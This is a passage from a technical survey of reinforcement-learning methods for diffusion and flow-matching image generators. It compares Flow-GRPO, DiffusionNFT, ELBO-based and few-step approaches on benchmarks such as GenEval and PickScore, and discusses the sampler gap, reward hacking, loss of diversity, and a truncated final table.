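$$dY=\frac{(1+\eta^2)\,u}{1+u^2}\,(c-Y)\,d\tau+\eta\sqrt{2u}\;dB,\qquad u=T-\tau,$$

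where $B$ is Brownian motion and $\eta$ is the noise scale. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the ODE, and $\eta=1$ gives the noise of the classic diffusion sampler. The samples start with a mean of 0. By the end, the fraction of their average distance from $c$ that remains is

$$(1+T^2)^{-(1+\eta^2)/2}.$$

For $T=10$ this is about 1% with $\eta=1$ and about 10% for the ODE.

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best final mean is $1/(1+\beta/2)$, which is 0.5 when $\beta=2$. A trainer using the SDE sets $c$ to 0.505, and the samples cover 99% of that distance, ending with a mean of 0.5. With the same $c$, the ODE sampler covers only 90% and ends at 0.455. The variance is 1 in both cases, so the expected reward is −1.25 for the SDE and −1.30 for the ODE, compared with −2 before training. The network's output is the correct score for a Gaussian centred on 0.505, but neither sampler quite reaches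 that mean.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the gap in this model is at most about $1/(2T)$, whatever the noise scale. Here the bound is 0.05, and the actual gap is 0.047. For another standard kind of diffusion, which keeps the total variance constant, the gap shrinks exponentially with $T^2$. The same bounds hold for mixtures of Gaussians that each have identity covariance, if their centres are perpendicular to the reward's target.

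For a general network they bound the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other:

$$W_2\big(p_{\text{ODE}},\,p_{\text{SDE}}\big)\le C\,\max(\eta,\eta^2)\,\sqrt{1+A}.$$

This bound assumes that time runs from 0 to 1, that the network's score changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the sample moves, and that the score's average squared size is at most $A$. The constant $C$ depends on $L$ and the noise schedule. If the reward also changes at a rate of at most $L_r$, the reward gap is at most $L_r$ times the bound.

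The bound limits how quickly the gap can grow with the noise, but it gives little information about the size of the gap in a real model. The bound is positive even for a perfect pretrained model, whose true gap is zero. It also doesn't apply to a reward that jumps, such as an object count or the threshold example, because such a reward has no finite $L_r$.

### The reward gap in image models

Sheng and colleagues then measured the gap by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps. Each cell gives the ODE score followed by the SDE score.

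| Training reward | Noise scale | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.32 | 5.38 | 0.253 | 20.69 |
| ImageReward | 1.0 | 0.84 / 0.92 | 5.64 / 5.72 | 0.268 / 0.271 | 20.89 / 20.94 |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.92 / 1.03 | 5.70 / 5.80 | 0.268 / 0.289 | 20.95 / 20.99 |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 5.61 / 5.74 | 0.266 / 0.269 | 20.90 / 20.95 |
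| PickScore | 1.0 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 5.56 / 5.68 | 0.265 / 0.267 | 21.11 / 21.28 |
| PickScore | 1.2 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 5.57 / 5.69 | 0.264 / 0.264 | 21.17 / 21.33 |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 5.60 / 5.77 | 0.264 / 0.262 | 21.10 / 21.36 |

After training with ImageReward at a noise scale of 1.2, the deterministic (ODE) sampler scored 0.11 less than the noisy one but 0.60 more than the original model. That the gap is much smaller than the improvement is the main argument for training with noise and deploying without it. A moderate increase in training noise, from the standard scale of 1.0 to 1.2, also raised the ODE sampler's score from 0.84 to 0.92.

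A noise scale of 1.5 was too high. With PickScore training, it produced the highest PickScore under the SDE but the lowest under the ODE, which is the sampler the developer would deploy.

Training probably did not cause most of this gap. Sheng and colleagues measured a gap of 0.160 on ImageReward before training, when in theory it should be zero. The pretrained network is imperfect and the sampler takes a finite number of steps, so fresh noise may help correct earlier mistakes. They also tracked the gap during a longer run that trained on PickScore at a scale of 1.2.

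| SDE score minus ODE score | Step 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,476 (collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
| PickScore | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.907 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gaps narrow as training proceeds. The gap did narrow for ImageReward, which the model did not train on, but for PickScore, which it did train on, the gap was wider than at the start for most of the run. When the rewards collapsed, both gaps became very large and the ODE sampler did worse, so a developer who watched only the training rewards would underestimate the damage.

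The results were better on FLUX.1, trained with MixGRPO's mixture of ODE and SDE steps. The gaps approached zero, and at a scale of 1.2 the pure ODE sampler earned a higher ImageReward score than the mixed sampler used in training.

### How much noise to add

Liu and colleagues varied the noise strength $a$ in Flow-GRPO. At 0.1, there was too little exploration and the reward rose slowly. A value of 0.7 gave enough exploration, but far larger values degraded the images so badly that training failed. Wang and Yu found similar results on text rendering. Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS both did best at 0.7, and neither converged properly at 0.1, although the number means something different in Flow-CPS.

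A more accurate step allows more noise. With PRECISE, Zou and colleagues found that PickScore results were stable for $a$ between 1 and 2, and worse at 0.5 and 2.5. Sheng and colleagues use a different noise scale, on which 1 corresponds to $a=1.41$ for a flow-matching path. Their best value, 1.2, is therefore about $a=1.7$, and 1.5, which they found excessive, is about $a=2.1$. The models and samplers differ, but both studies suggest that Flow-GRPO's $a=0.7$ is low for a sampler that handles large steps well.

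The timing of the noise also affects fidelity. Zou and colleagues calculate the ratio of the extra denoising required by the SDE's correction to the denoising that the velocity already does. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, this ratio is $a^2/2$ throughout, or about 25% for $a=0.7$. DanceGRPO uses a constant $\sigma_t$ of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.5% at $t=0.9$ and 40% at $t=0.1$. As a result, it explores little while the layout is forming and disturbs fine detail later. Using the PRECISE step in DanceGRPO, with the higher noise strength that this step allowed, raised its PickScore by 0.83. Changing the schedule as well added another 0.49.

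### Solvers, computation and credit

A high-order ODE solver saves steps by combining several velocity estimates along a smooth path. Fresh noise makes the path jagged, and He and colleagues list incompatibility with these solvers as a drawback of SDE-based GRPO. This restriction partly reflects which solvers are used in practice, since Wang and Yu show that DPM-Solver++, an existing family of stochastic solvers, preserves the noise level even in its higher-order versions.

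*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* identifies the need for a full rollout for every image in a group as Flow-GRPO's main bottleneck. Developers therefore train with few sampling steps per rollout, which is when the SDE's discretisation error is largest.

*MixGRPO* (2025) reduces the problem by adding noise only within a window of consecutive steps. The sampler takes ODE steps before and after the window, and GRPO trains only the steps inside it. The window moves from the early steps towards the later ones as training continues. In continuous time, the mixed sampler has the same marginal distributions as the ODE. GRPO doesn't need probabilities for the ODE steps, so a trainer can use a faster solver for them.

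The window also limits how many steps share the credit for an image. Flow-GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, although the steps do different jobs. Savani and colleagues explain the difference with the signal-to-noise ratio at spatial frequency $k$, which is

$$\Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

for natural images, with $\alpha$ greater than zero. Take $\alpha=2$. A coarse feature whose signal reaches a given strength relative to the noise at $t=0.5$ is then visible long before a feature ten times finer, which reaches the same strength only at $t=0.09$. Early steps therefore settle the composition and late steps the texture.

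They also object that a rollout can begin with a mistake, such as the wrong colour for an object, and recover later. If the final image scores well, the update reinforces the mistake too. This makes the estimate of the policy gradient noisier, so training needs more images. The estimate is still correct on average, because mistakes that usually lower the reward receive lower advantages over many rollouts.

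Savani and colleagues' solution is to estimate the final image at each step and score it. From each noisy sample, they take five ODE steps to a clean image and compute its reward. Each step's credit is the change in that reward. If these estimates equalled the true expected reward from each point, the change would be an unbiased measure of the step's advantage. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* raises the complication that an early step can have delayed effects on later ones. Savani and colleagues tried giving steps partial credit for later gains but found no significant improvement.

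With PickScore as the reward, the extra scoring increased the time to generate a batch from 13.7 to 24.4 seconds. Total training time still fell by 20% to 40%, depending on the reward, because the method needed far fewer updates. After training on PickScore, the method scored 71% on GenEval with classifier-free guidance, and Flow-GRPO scored 68%. Both scored 60% without guidance.

### A similar mismatch in language models

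Language models sample tokens at random in both training and deployment, but the two can still differ. Developers usually generate rollouts with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software. Because the two programs differ in numerical precision and implementation, they assign different probabilities to the same text, even with the same parameters.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the usual objective therefore improves the wrong policy. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in the training software after update $k$, $\mu_k$ the policy in the inference software, and $J$ expected reward. Then

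$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]+\big[J(\pi_k)-J(\mu_k)\big].$$

The deployed policy improves by as much as the training policy does, plus or minus any change in the gap between them. This also holds for image samplers. When Sheng and colleagues trained on ImageReward and tested on prompts about animals, the SDE score rose from 0.54 to 1.03 and the ODE score from 0.38 to 0.92. The gap between them narrowed by 0.05, so the ODE sampler gained 0.54 and the SDE sampler 0.49.

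Liang and colleagues' method first reweights each rollout by the ratio of its probabilities under the two programs, up to a limit. After each update, it estimates the new gap from fresh validation rollouts and undoes the update if the deployed policy seems to have fallen too far behind. They tested it with the inference software running at 8-bit precision, which makes the mismatch unusually large. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 66.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary GRPO, whose performance later deteriorated. Undoing updates at random did not prevent a collapse, even though it undid more updates than their method did.

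The reweighting has no direct equivalent for image models, because an ODE sampler's steps have no probabilities to put in the ratio. The second part would be easier to copy, since a trainer could generate validation images with the ODE sampler after each round, score them with the same reward, and return to the previous parameters if the score dropped.

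## How the approaches compare on the same model

Many researchers test their methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, often with the same low-rank adapters, groups of 24 images and a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. Their results therefore give some indication of whether the gains come from the loss, the likelihood estimate or the sampler that generates the training images. The published speed-ups over Flow-GRPO range from about 3 to 25 times, but they aren't enough to identify the source, because they usually come from changing several of these at once, and sometimes the starting point as well.

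### The effect of guidance on the starting score

With the same weights, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 24% on GenEval without classifier-free guidance and 63% with it. Guidance also raises text-rendering accuracy from 12% to 59%.

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 24% to 98% within 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 95% after more than 5,000. DiffusionNFT started without guidance and Flow-GRPO with it. Turning on guidance alone raises the original model's score from 24% to 63%. Compared with that guided score, DiffusionNFT gained 35 points and Flow-GRPO gained 32.

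DiffusionNFT started low and so had more to improve, which means the low start does not exaggerate its speed. The finished model also needs no guidance, which halves the computation for each image it generates.

Zheng and colleagues also trained both methods from the unguided model, with one reward at a time and ten sampling steps.

| Model | Iterations | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
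|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guidance | – | 24% | 12% | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | – | 63% | 59% | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 4,000 | 97% | 30% | 21.78 | 0.74 |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on GenEval | 1,000 | 98% | 36% | 21.92 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore | 4,000 | 54% | 60% | 23.62 | 1.17 |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on PickScore | 2,000 | 53% | 64% | 24.03 | 1.29 |

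Starting from the same model, DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO finish one point apart on GenEval, so DiffusionNFT's main advantage there is speed. On text rendering, DiffusionNFT reached 97% after 150 iterations, and Flow-GRPO reached 96% after 1,000. Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT to be 3 to 25 times faster in running time across the four tasks they tested.

### Varying the loss, the likelihood and the sampler

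DiffusionNFT differs from Flow-GRPO in its loss, its sampler and its use of finished images instead of sampling paths. Choi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. They compared GRPO with three losses of their own: the exact policy gradient, the proximal version, which penalises changes between rounds, and the regression version, which uses least squares. They estimated likelihoods from the Gaussian steps of the sampling path or from the ELBO of the finished image. They generated training images with a 40-step SDE sampler or a 10-step ODE sampler, and used guidance in only one run.

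| Loss | Likelihood | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Path | SDE | 92% | 21.39 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
| Exact | Path | SDE with guidance | 95% | 22.48 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
| Exact | ELBO | SDE | 90% | 22.00 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
| Exact | ELBO | ODE | 96% | 22.77 | 5.33 | 1.19 |
| Proximal | ELBO | SDE | 96% | 23.25 | 5.47 | 1.35 |
| Proximal | ELBO | ODE | 96% | 22.85 | 5.33 | 1.26 |
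| Regression | ELBO | SDE | 94% | 22.79 | 5.26 | 1.16 |
| Regression | ELBO | ODE | 96% | 22.97 | 5.42 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 94% | 22.45 | 5.10 | 1.03 |

With the ELBO and ODE sampling, all four losses score within two points of each other on GenEval, which supports Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the loss matters little. With SDE sampling, the range is wider, from 90% to 96%, and the lowest-scoring run was the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable. When Choi and colleagues repeated two of the ODE settings three times, GenEval varied by a point or less, but PickScore had a standard deviation of up to 0.35, which is at least as large as many of the PickScore differences in the table.

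Their other conclusion, that the likelihood estimate is the dominant factor, needs more qualification. The grid has no row that combines path likelihoods with ODE sampling, because an ODE step has no density, and it includes path likelihoods with only one loss. Only one pair of rows, which uses the exact loss with unguided SDE sampling, differs in the estimate alone. In that pair, the ELBO improved PickScore and the aesthetic score but lowered GenEval from 92% to 90% and ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.75, so it does not clearly produce a better final model when the sampler stays the same.

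The stronger evidence for it is training time. Choi and colleagues measured the GPU hours needed to reach 95% on GenEval.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Proximal loss, ELBO, ODE | 90 |
| Regression loss, ELBO, ODE | 102 |
| ELBO, SDE | about 340 |
| Flow-GRPO (path likelihoods, SDE) | 423 |
| Exact loss, path likelihoods, SDE | 750, reaching only 93% |

The figure of 340 follows from their statement that this combination was 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Their best method was about 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO and, they report, twice as fast as DiffusionNFT.

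Changing the estimate saved about 80 hours, and changing the sampler saved another 250. The two ELBO versions needed similar numbers of prompts, so the second saving comes almost entirely from using 10 sampling steps instead of 40. The first saving understates the ELBO's contribution. Flow-GRPO used ten guided steps per image, or 20 network evaluations. The ELBO run with SDE sampling used 40 evaluations per image and still finished sooner, so it must have learned more from each image. The ELBO also makes the ODE sampler usable in a policy gradient, so the second saving depends on it too.

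The results evidently depend on the rest of the training recipe as well as on the likelihood estimate. The methods in the last two rows of the table both use path likelihoods and SDE sampling, yet one took nearly twice as long as the other and stopped at a lower score. Advantage Weighted Matching, which also uses an ELBO-based ratio, reached only 89% when Choi and colleagues ran it with its published settings but without guidance.

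Choi and colleagues also report a rise from 24% to 95% on GenEval, but they trained without guidance and tested with it, so the comparable starting score, with guidance, is 63%. Their method carries over to other settings. It scored 93% on 20 object classes absent from training, compared with 90% for Flow-GRPO, and it raised FLUX.1-dev from 66% to 93%.

Different researchers' speed-up figures are not directly comparable. Choi and colleagues report that their method is 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO and twice as fast as DiffusionNFT. That would make DiffusionNFT about 2.3 times faster than Flow-GRPO on GenEval, which is below the range Zheng and colleagues report. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* credits Advantage Weighted Matching with a 24-fold speed-up at comparable or better quality, which is hard to reconcile with the method's 89% here. These speed-ups depend on the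 target score, the guidance setting and how carefully researchers tuned the slower method. Methods that learn from finished images probably train several times faster than Flow-GRPO, but the figures are too inconsistent to rank those methods reliably against each other.

### Preference pairs, weighted regression and reward gradients

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three simpler ways of using the same groups of 24 images. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the best image in each group. Weighted regression gave each image a weight that rose with its reward. Flow-DPO treated the best image as preferred and the worst as rejected. Each method had an offline version, in which the original model generated all the images, and an online version, which updated the generating model every 40 steps.

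Flow-GRPO performed much better than the other approaches, both on GenEval-style prompts and with PickScore as the reward. Online Flow-DPO came second and beat its offline version. Weighted regression did not improve over time. Liu and colleagues also tried different strengths for Flow-DPO's penalty and found that training could collapse if the penalty was too weak.

This is decent evidence for Flow-GRPO as a whole, but weaker evidence for policy gradients in particular. Flow-GRPO learned from all 24 images, Flow-DPO from two and supervised fine-tuning from one. The online baselines also learned from images made by a generator that could be up to 40 steps out of date. Later methods suggest that these disadvantages mattered. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, direct group preference optimization (DGPO) keeps a DPO-like loss but applies it to the whole group, samples with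 an ODE, and trains about 20 times faster than existing methods. DiffusionNFT applied a similar fix to weighted regression by adding a term for bad images.

Reward backpropagation is harder to compare because researchers rarely test it against policy gradients with the same reward. The GenEval experiment with LeapAlign is an exception, although it used FLUX.1-dev. Liang and colleagues ran LeapAlign, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO with the same prompts, HPSv2.1 reward and number of updates.

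LeapAlign beat MixGRPO by only two points overall, but the gaps were larger on several tasks. It led by ten points on matching attributes to objects (66% to 56%), six on relative position and three on drawing two objects, but trailed by more than seven on counting. The reward was a differentiable network, which suits LeapAlign, and equal numbers of updates can require different amounts of computation. The result shows that reward gradients are competitive when a suitable reward exists.

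On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues tested only methods that use the reward's gradient. After 200 updates, LeapAlign raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.297 to 0.392, while ReFL and DRTune both reached 0.383 and DRaFT-LV reached 0.351. A matched comparison of these methods with DiffusionNFT or an ELBO-based policy gradient on this model would be more useful than another comparison between methods of the same kind.

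### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained models using Flow-GRPO with and without its KL penalty, then tested them on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks. DeQA is a multimodal language model that rates images for distortion and damaged texture.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
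|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval models have the same score, but one produces visibly damaged pictures. The reward comes from an object detector that checks whether the right objects are in the right places. It doesn't measure texture, so training can ruin the texture without lowering the reward.

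Liu and colleagues found that the penalty does more than stopping training early. With the penalty, the model eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised model while keeping its image quality, although training took longer. They set the penalty's strength to 0.04 for the GenEval and text tasks and 0.01 for PickScore, and still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

Methods that train on finished images can also lower scores on measures they weren't trained on. In Zheng and colleagues' runs from the unguided model, training on GenEval alone left both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT below the guided original on PickScore, ImageReward and text rendering. Both still beat the unguided original, so it is debatable whether training did damage or just failed to recover everything that guidance provides. The damage is clearer in Choi and colleagues' grid, where the unguided path-likelihood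 run reached 92% on GenEval but had an aesthetic score of 4.55, compared with 5.13 for the original model even without guidance.

One remedy is to train on several rewards. Zheng and colleagues trained a single DiffusionNFT model on GenEval, text rendering and three automatic measures of preference and prompt agreement. They started with the three automatic measures because the unguided model's images were so poor, and added the other two rewards later. After 1,700 iterations the model scored 94% on GenEval and 91% on text rendering. It also scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not a training reward, while Flow-GRPO's published models, each trained for one task, scored between 0.95 and 1.29.

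Extra rewards also complicate comparisons. For text rendering, Choi and colleagues added PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a text-image similarity score to the reward. Their model then beat Flow-GRPO's published text model on all three, but that model had been trained on text accuracy alone. The two models' text scores, 94% and 92%, are a fairer comparison.

### Loss of diversity

Training on PickScore without a KL penalty did no obvious harm in the table above. PickScore and the quality measures reward many of the same features, so they rose together. But Liu and colleagues found that the images converged on a single style and that different seeds gave nearly identical results, both of which the penalty prevented.

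The scores in the table could not have revealed the collapse because each one rates a single image at a time, so a model that draws the same excellent picture for every seed still gets an excellent average. The collapse also undermines further training. As the images become more alike, so do their rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies the small differences that remain, meaningful or not.

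*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes several ways to make generated images more diverse. DiverseGRPO clusters a group's images by meaning and gives a bonus to those in small clusters. It also applies a stronger KL penalty in the early sampling steps. The survey reports that this method increases semantic diversity by 13% to 18% at the same quality. DRIFT varies the training prompts slightly and changes how it selects samples and shapes rewards. It reportedly increases diversity by 9% to 43% at equal alignment scores. Pro-GRPO generates more images than it needs and keeps a varied subset for training.

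Other methods try to correct the reward or the constraints on training. D²-Align looks for a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to its stylistic bias, and removes that direction. GARDO applies its penalty only to images about which the reward model is uncertain, on the theory that hacking tends to occur there. In Flow-GRPO, probability ratios drift below 1 during training, so clipping limits placed evenly around 1 no longer restrain updates as intended. GRPO-Guard recentres the ratios before clipping them.

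These remedies have different aims and their reported gains are measured differently, so it is unclear which works best or whether they combine well. The KL penalty is simple and already part of most methods, but it slows training, so runs without it tend to look better in headline speed comparisons.

### Automatic scores and alignment

GenEval no longer separates the best methods well. Its standard test has 553 prompts with four images each, so at 95% accuracy the standard error is about half a percentage point, even if every image is treated as independent. Retraining the same method can move the score by another point. The gap between 95% and 98% is probably real, but it is a poor reason to prefer one method when the methods might differ far more in image quality and diversity.

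A different weakness of the preference scores is that they may share the same biases. Researchers often train on PickScore or HPSv2.1 and treat ImageReward as an independent check, but all three models were trained on people's choices between generated images. A rise in all three scores is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions need testing with diversity measures, other architectures and other tasks. Having people rate several images for each prompt would help more, since they could notice both the damaged textures and the repeated compositions.

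Even a perfect measurement of this kind would show only how well a method optimises its reward. Choi and colleagues warn that people could use their method to create harmful and offensive images, and a model would lose no points on these benchmarks for producing them. The text-rendering reward, for example, compares the letters in the image with the letters in the prompt, so a threat would get full marks if it were spelled correctly.

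## Generators that need only one or a few steps

Few-step generators produce an image in one to four network evaluations, while ordinary diffusion and flow-matching models take tens. This suits reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts usually takes most of the training time. But few-step generators have few sampling steps at which a trainer could add noise, and those steps are too long for the usual method of adding it.

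### Long jumps and average velocities

A consistency model takes a noisy sample at any time $t$ and returns the clean sample at the end of its ODE path. MeanFlow, introduced in 2025, can jump to any earlier time $s$ because it learns the average velocity along the path:

$$x_s=x_t-(t-s)\,u,\qquad u=\frac{1}{t-s}\int_s^t v(x_{t'},t')\,dt'.$$

Developers can also distil a slow model into a fast one. In distribution matching distillation, a few-step student learns to match its teacher's distribution of images without having to follow the teacher's sampling paths.

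Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler computes its drift correction from the instantaneous velocity, which can be very different from the average velocity. Suppose the data are standard normal and a sample is at 1 when $t=0.5$. The instantaneous velocity there is 0, so the predicted noise is 1. But the path from that point ends at 1.41, so its average velocity is −0.83. Using the average velocity in the same formula gives a predicted noise of 0.59, which is 41% too low.

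Long jumps are also a problem. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Flow-Map GRPO*, prove that the outcome of an SDE over a long interval is not generally Gaussian, because noise added early changes the later drift. The probability of the step then has no simple formula, and splitting the step into many small Gaussian ones would make the generator slow again.

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested ignoring the difference between the two velocities by putting a distilled model's average velocity into Flow-GRPO, Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT without other changes. Each method then reached a lower best score on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, than its version adapted to few-step models.

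### Jumping to an anchor and resampling

Flow-Map GRPO keeps the jump unchanged and adds randomness after it. From the landing point $x_r$, the sampler moves deterministically to another point on the path, called the anchor, and then draws a random sample at time $r$ conditioned on the anchor. If the jumps are accurate and the conditional distribution is correct, the new sample has the same marginal distribution as $x_r$.

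For MeanFlow, the anchor is slightly closer to the data, a time $h$ further along. Going there and coming back through a short SDE step gives

$$\tilde x_r=x_r-\frac{h\lambda^2}{1-r}\,\hat x_1+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{2hr}{1-r}}\;z,\qquad \hat x_1=x_r+(1-r)\,v_\theta(x_r,r),$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The network supplies the instantaneous velocity $v_\theta$ when it receives an interval of zero length, so the generator doesn't need retraining. The new sample is Gaussian around a known mean, and GRPO can compute its probability ratio as usual.

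Li and colleagues bound the error of this formula for small $h$, and they set $h$ to 1% of the jump. But the formula depends on $h$ and $\lambda$ only through $\lambda^2h$, so their $\lambda$ of 5 or 7 gives the same result as $\lambda=1$ with an interval of 25% or 49% of the jump. Neither interval is small. With $\lambda=5$, the formula adds the same noise and correction as a single Flow-GRPO step of the jump's full length at strength 0.7, when both are evaluated at the landing point.

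This much noise damages the images used in training. Before any reinforcement learning, switching a MeanFlow version of FLUX.1-lite from deterministic to noisy sampling lowered its DeQA image-quality score from 4.17 to 3.03. As with Flow-GRPO, images generated in deployment won't necessarily be damaged, because MeanFlow returns to deterministic sampling there.

Consistency models use the clean image as the anchor. The sampler predicts it and adds fresh noise $z$ to reach level $r$, giving the next sample $(1-r)\hat x_0+rz$. Consistency models already sample this way when they take several steps, and an earlier method, RLCM, had applied policy gradients to those steps. An anchor halfway along the path works badly with this rule because it still contains some of the original noise, and the fresh noise would have to be consistent with it. When Li and colleagues used such an anchor anyway and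 trained on text rendering, accuracy rose only from 35% to 37%, and all five measures of general quality fell.

They tested the correction on ImageNet, rewarding each image for bringing its group closer to a set of real photographs. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

| Noise added after each MeanFlow jump | Distance after training |
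|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.4 |
| Scheduled, with correction | 16.7 |
| Constant, with correction | 32.7 |
| Scheduled, without correction | 70.1 |
| Constant, without correction | 49.3 |

Höllmer and Martiniani could omit the correction in their work on crystals because they added very little noise. Here the noise is much stronger, and training without the correction left the model far worse than before training.

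Li and colleagues then trained the two versions of FLUX.1-lite with five sampling steps and no KL penalty.

| Generator | Reward | Score before | Score after | DeQA before | DeQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow | Text rendering | 35% | 85% | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Consistency | Text rendering | 49% | 89% | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| MeanFlow | GenEval | 50% | 85% | 4.17 | 3.21 |
| Consistency | GenEval | 45% | 80% | 3.75 | 3.89 |

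The gains carry over to other numbers of steps. MeanFlow's text accuracy rose from 29% to 77% with four steps and from 55% to 94% with 16. Image quality held up in three of the four runs but fell sharply in the other, which trained MeanFlow on GenEval. These results come from one training run per setting.

Flow-Map GRPO leaves the sampler's last step out of the ratio because that step is deterministic and has no probability density. The omission matters little on the ImageNet schedule, where the last step covers only the final 5% of the path. It matters more when a generator has few steps and the last one covers much of the path.

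### A gradient in two parts

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, include that last step. They start from the teacher's distribution and tilt it towards high rewards, $p^*\propto p_{\text{teacher}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The student's divergence from this target splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)=D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{teacher}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]+\text{constant}.$$

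The first part is ordinary distribution matching distillation. Its gradient depends on the difference between the student's score and the teacher's, and an extra network estimates the student's score, which changes during training. The second part is expected reward, so distillation itself acts as the KL penalty.

The student takes $K=4$ steps with the Flow-CPS sampler, which adds noise at every step except the last. Huang and colleagues set its noise parameter to 0.9, which replaces about 98% of the noise variance each time. Let $x_{t_k}$ be the sample after step $k$, and let $G_\theta$ be the final, deterministic step. The parameters affect the reward by changing which samples reach the last step and by changing what that step does with them. The product rule gives one term for each:

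$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)]=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t_k}\mid x_{t_{k-1}})\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(x_{t_{K-1}})}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla r(x_0)\Big].$$

The first term is a policy gradient over the noisy steps. The second backpropagates the reward through one network evaluation, which avoids the long product of Jacobians that makes such backpropagation difficult in ordinary samplers.

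GRPO advantages replace the raw reward in the first term. To reduce the variance of the estimate, Huang and colleagues pick two of the three noisy steps for each prompt and train only those. Every image in the group gets the same fresh noise at the remaining step, so the noise from this step no longer adds to the differences in reward.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ordinary GRPO on the noisy steps raised PickScore from 22.51 to 23.31. Sharing noise raised it to 23.45, and adding the last-step term raised it to 23.57. The last-step term left HPSv2 almost unchanged, so most of the improvement came from the policy gradient. That term also needs a differentiable reward, so if the reward were an object count, which is not differentiable, training would not account for the last step's effect.

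Huang and colleagues compared a four-step version of the related model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with the original, which uses 100 evaluations with guidance. The four-step version scored higher on PickScore (22.86 versus 22.32) and ImageReward (1.30 versus 1.08), although neither was a training reward. Training the four-step FLUX.2 4B on several rewards raised its GenEval score from 77% to 90%. Its text rendering score also rose, from 64% to 69%, although text rendering was not one of the rewards.

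### A learned stand-in for the reward

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reward gradients even when the original reward is not differentiable. Its generator is a four-step student that samples deterministically, so each partly generated sample leads to exactly one image, and that image's reward is the exact reward for every sample on its path. If the sampler added noise, the same partly generated sample could lead to many images, and one image's reward would be a noisy estimate of the average reward of those images.

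The stand-in is a second diffusion model. As in Diffusion-DPO, its implicit reward $\tilde r_\phi(x)$ is high when it denoises a sample better than a reference model does. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of images, the real reward gives them advantages $A_i$, and the stand-in learns to rank the above-average samples over the rest. With the weights that Luo and colleagues use, the underlying loss simplifies to

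$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i A_i\,\tilde r_\phi(x_i)\Big).$$

The advantages sum to zero, so the intractable constant in each implicit reward cancels, as it does for a pair in DPO. In practice, Luo and colleagues minimise an upper bound on this loss, computed from denoising errors.

The generator then follows the gradient of the stand-in $\tilde r_\phi$, which plays the same role as the critic in a deterministic policy gradient. A distribution-matching penalty keeps the generator near the original diffusion model. All the variation in its outputs comes from the starting noise, and training never uses the generator's likelihood.

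| Model | Network evaluations | GenEval | Text rendering | DeQA |
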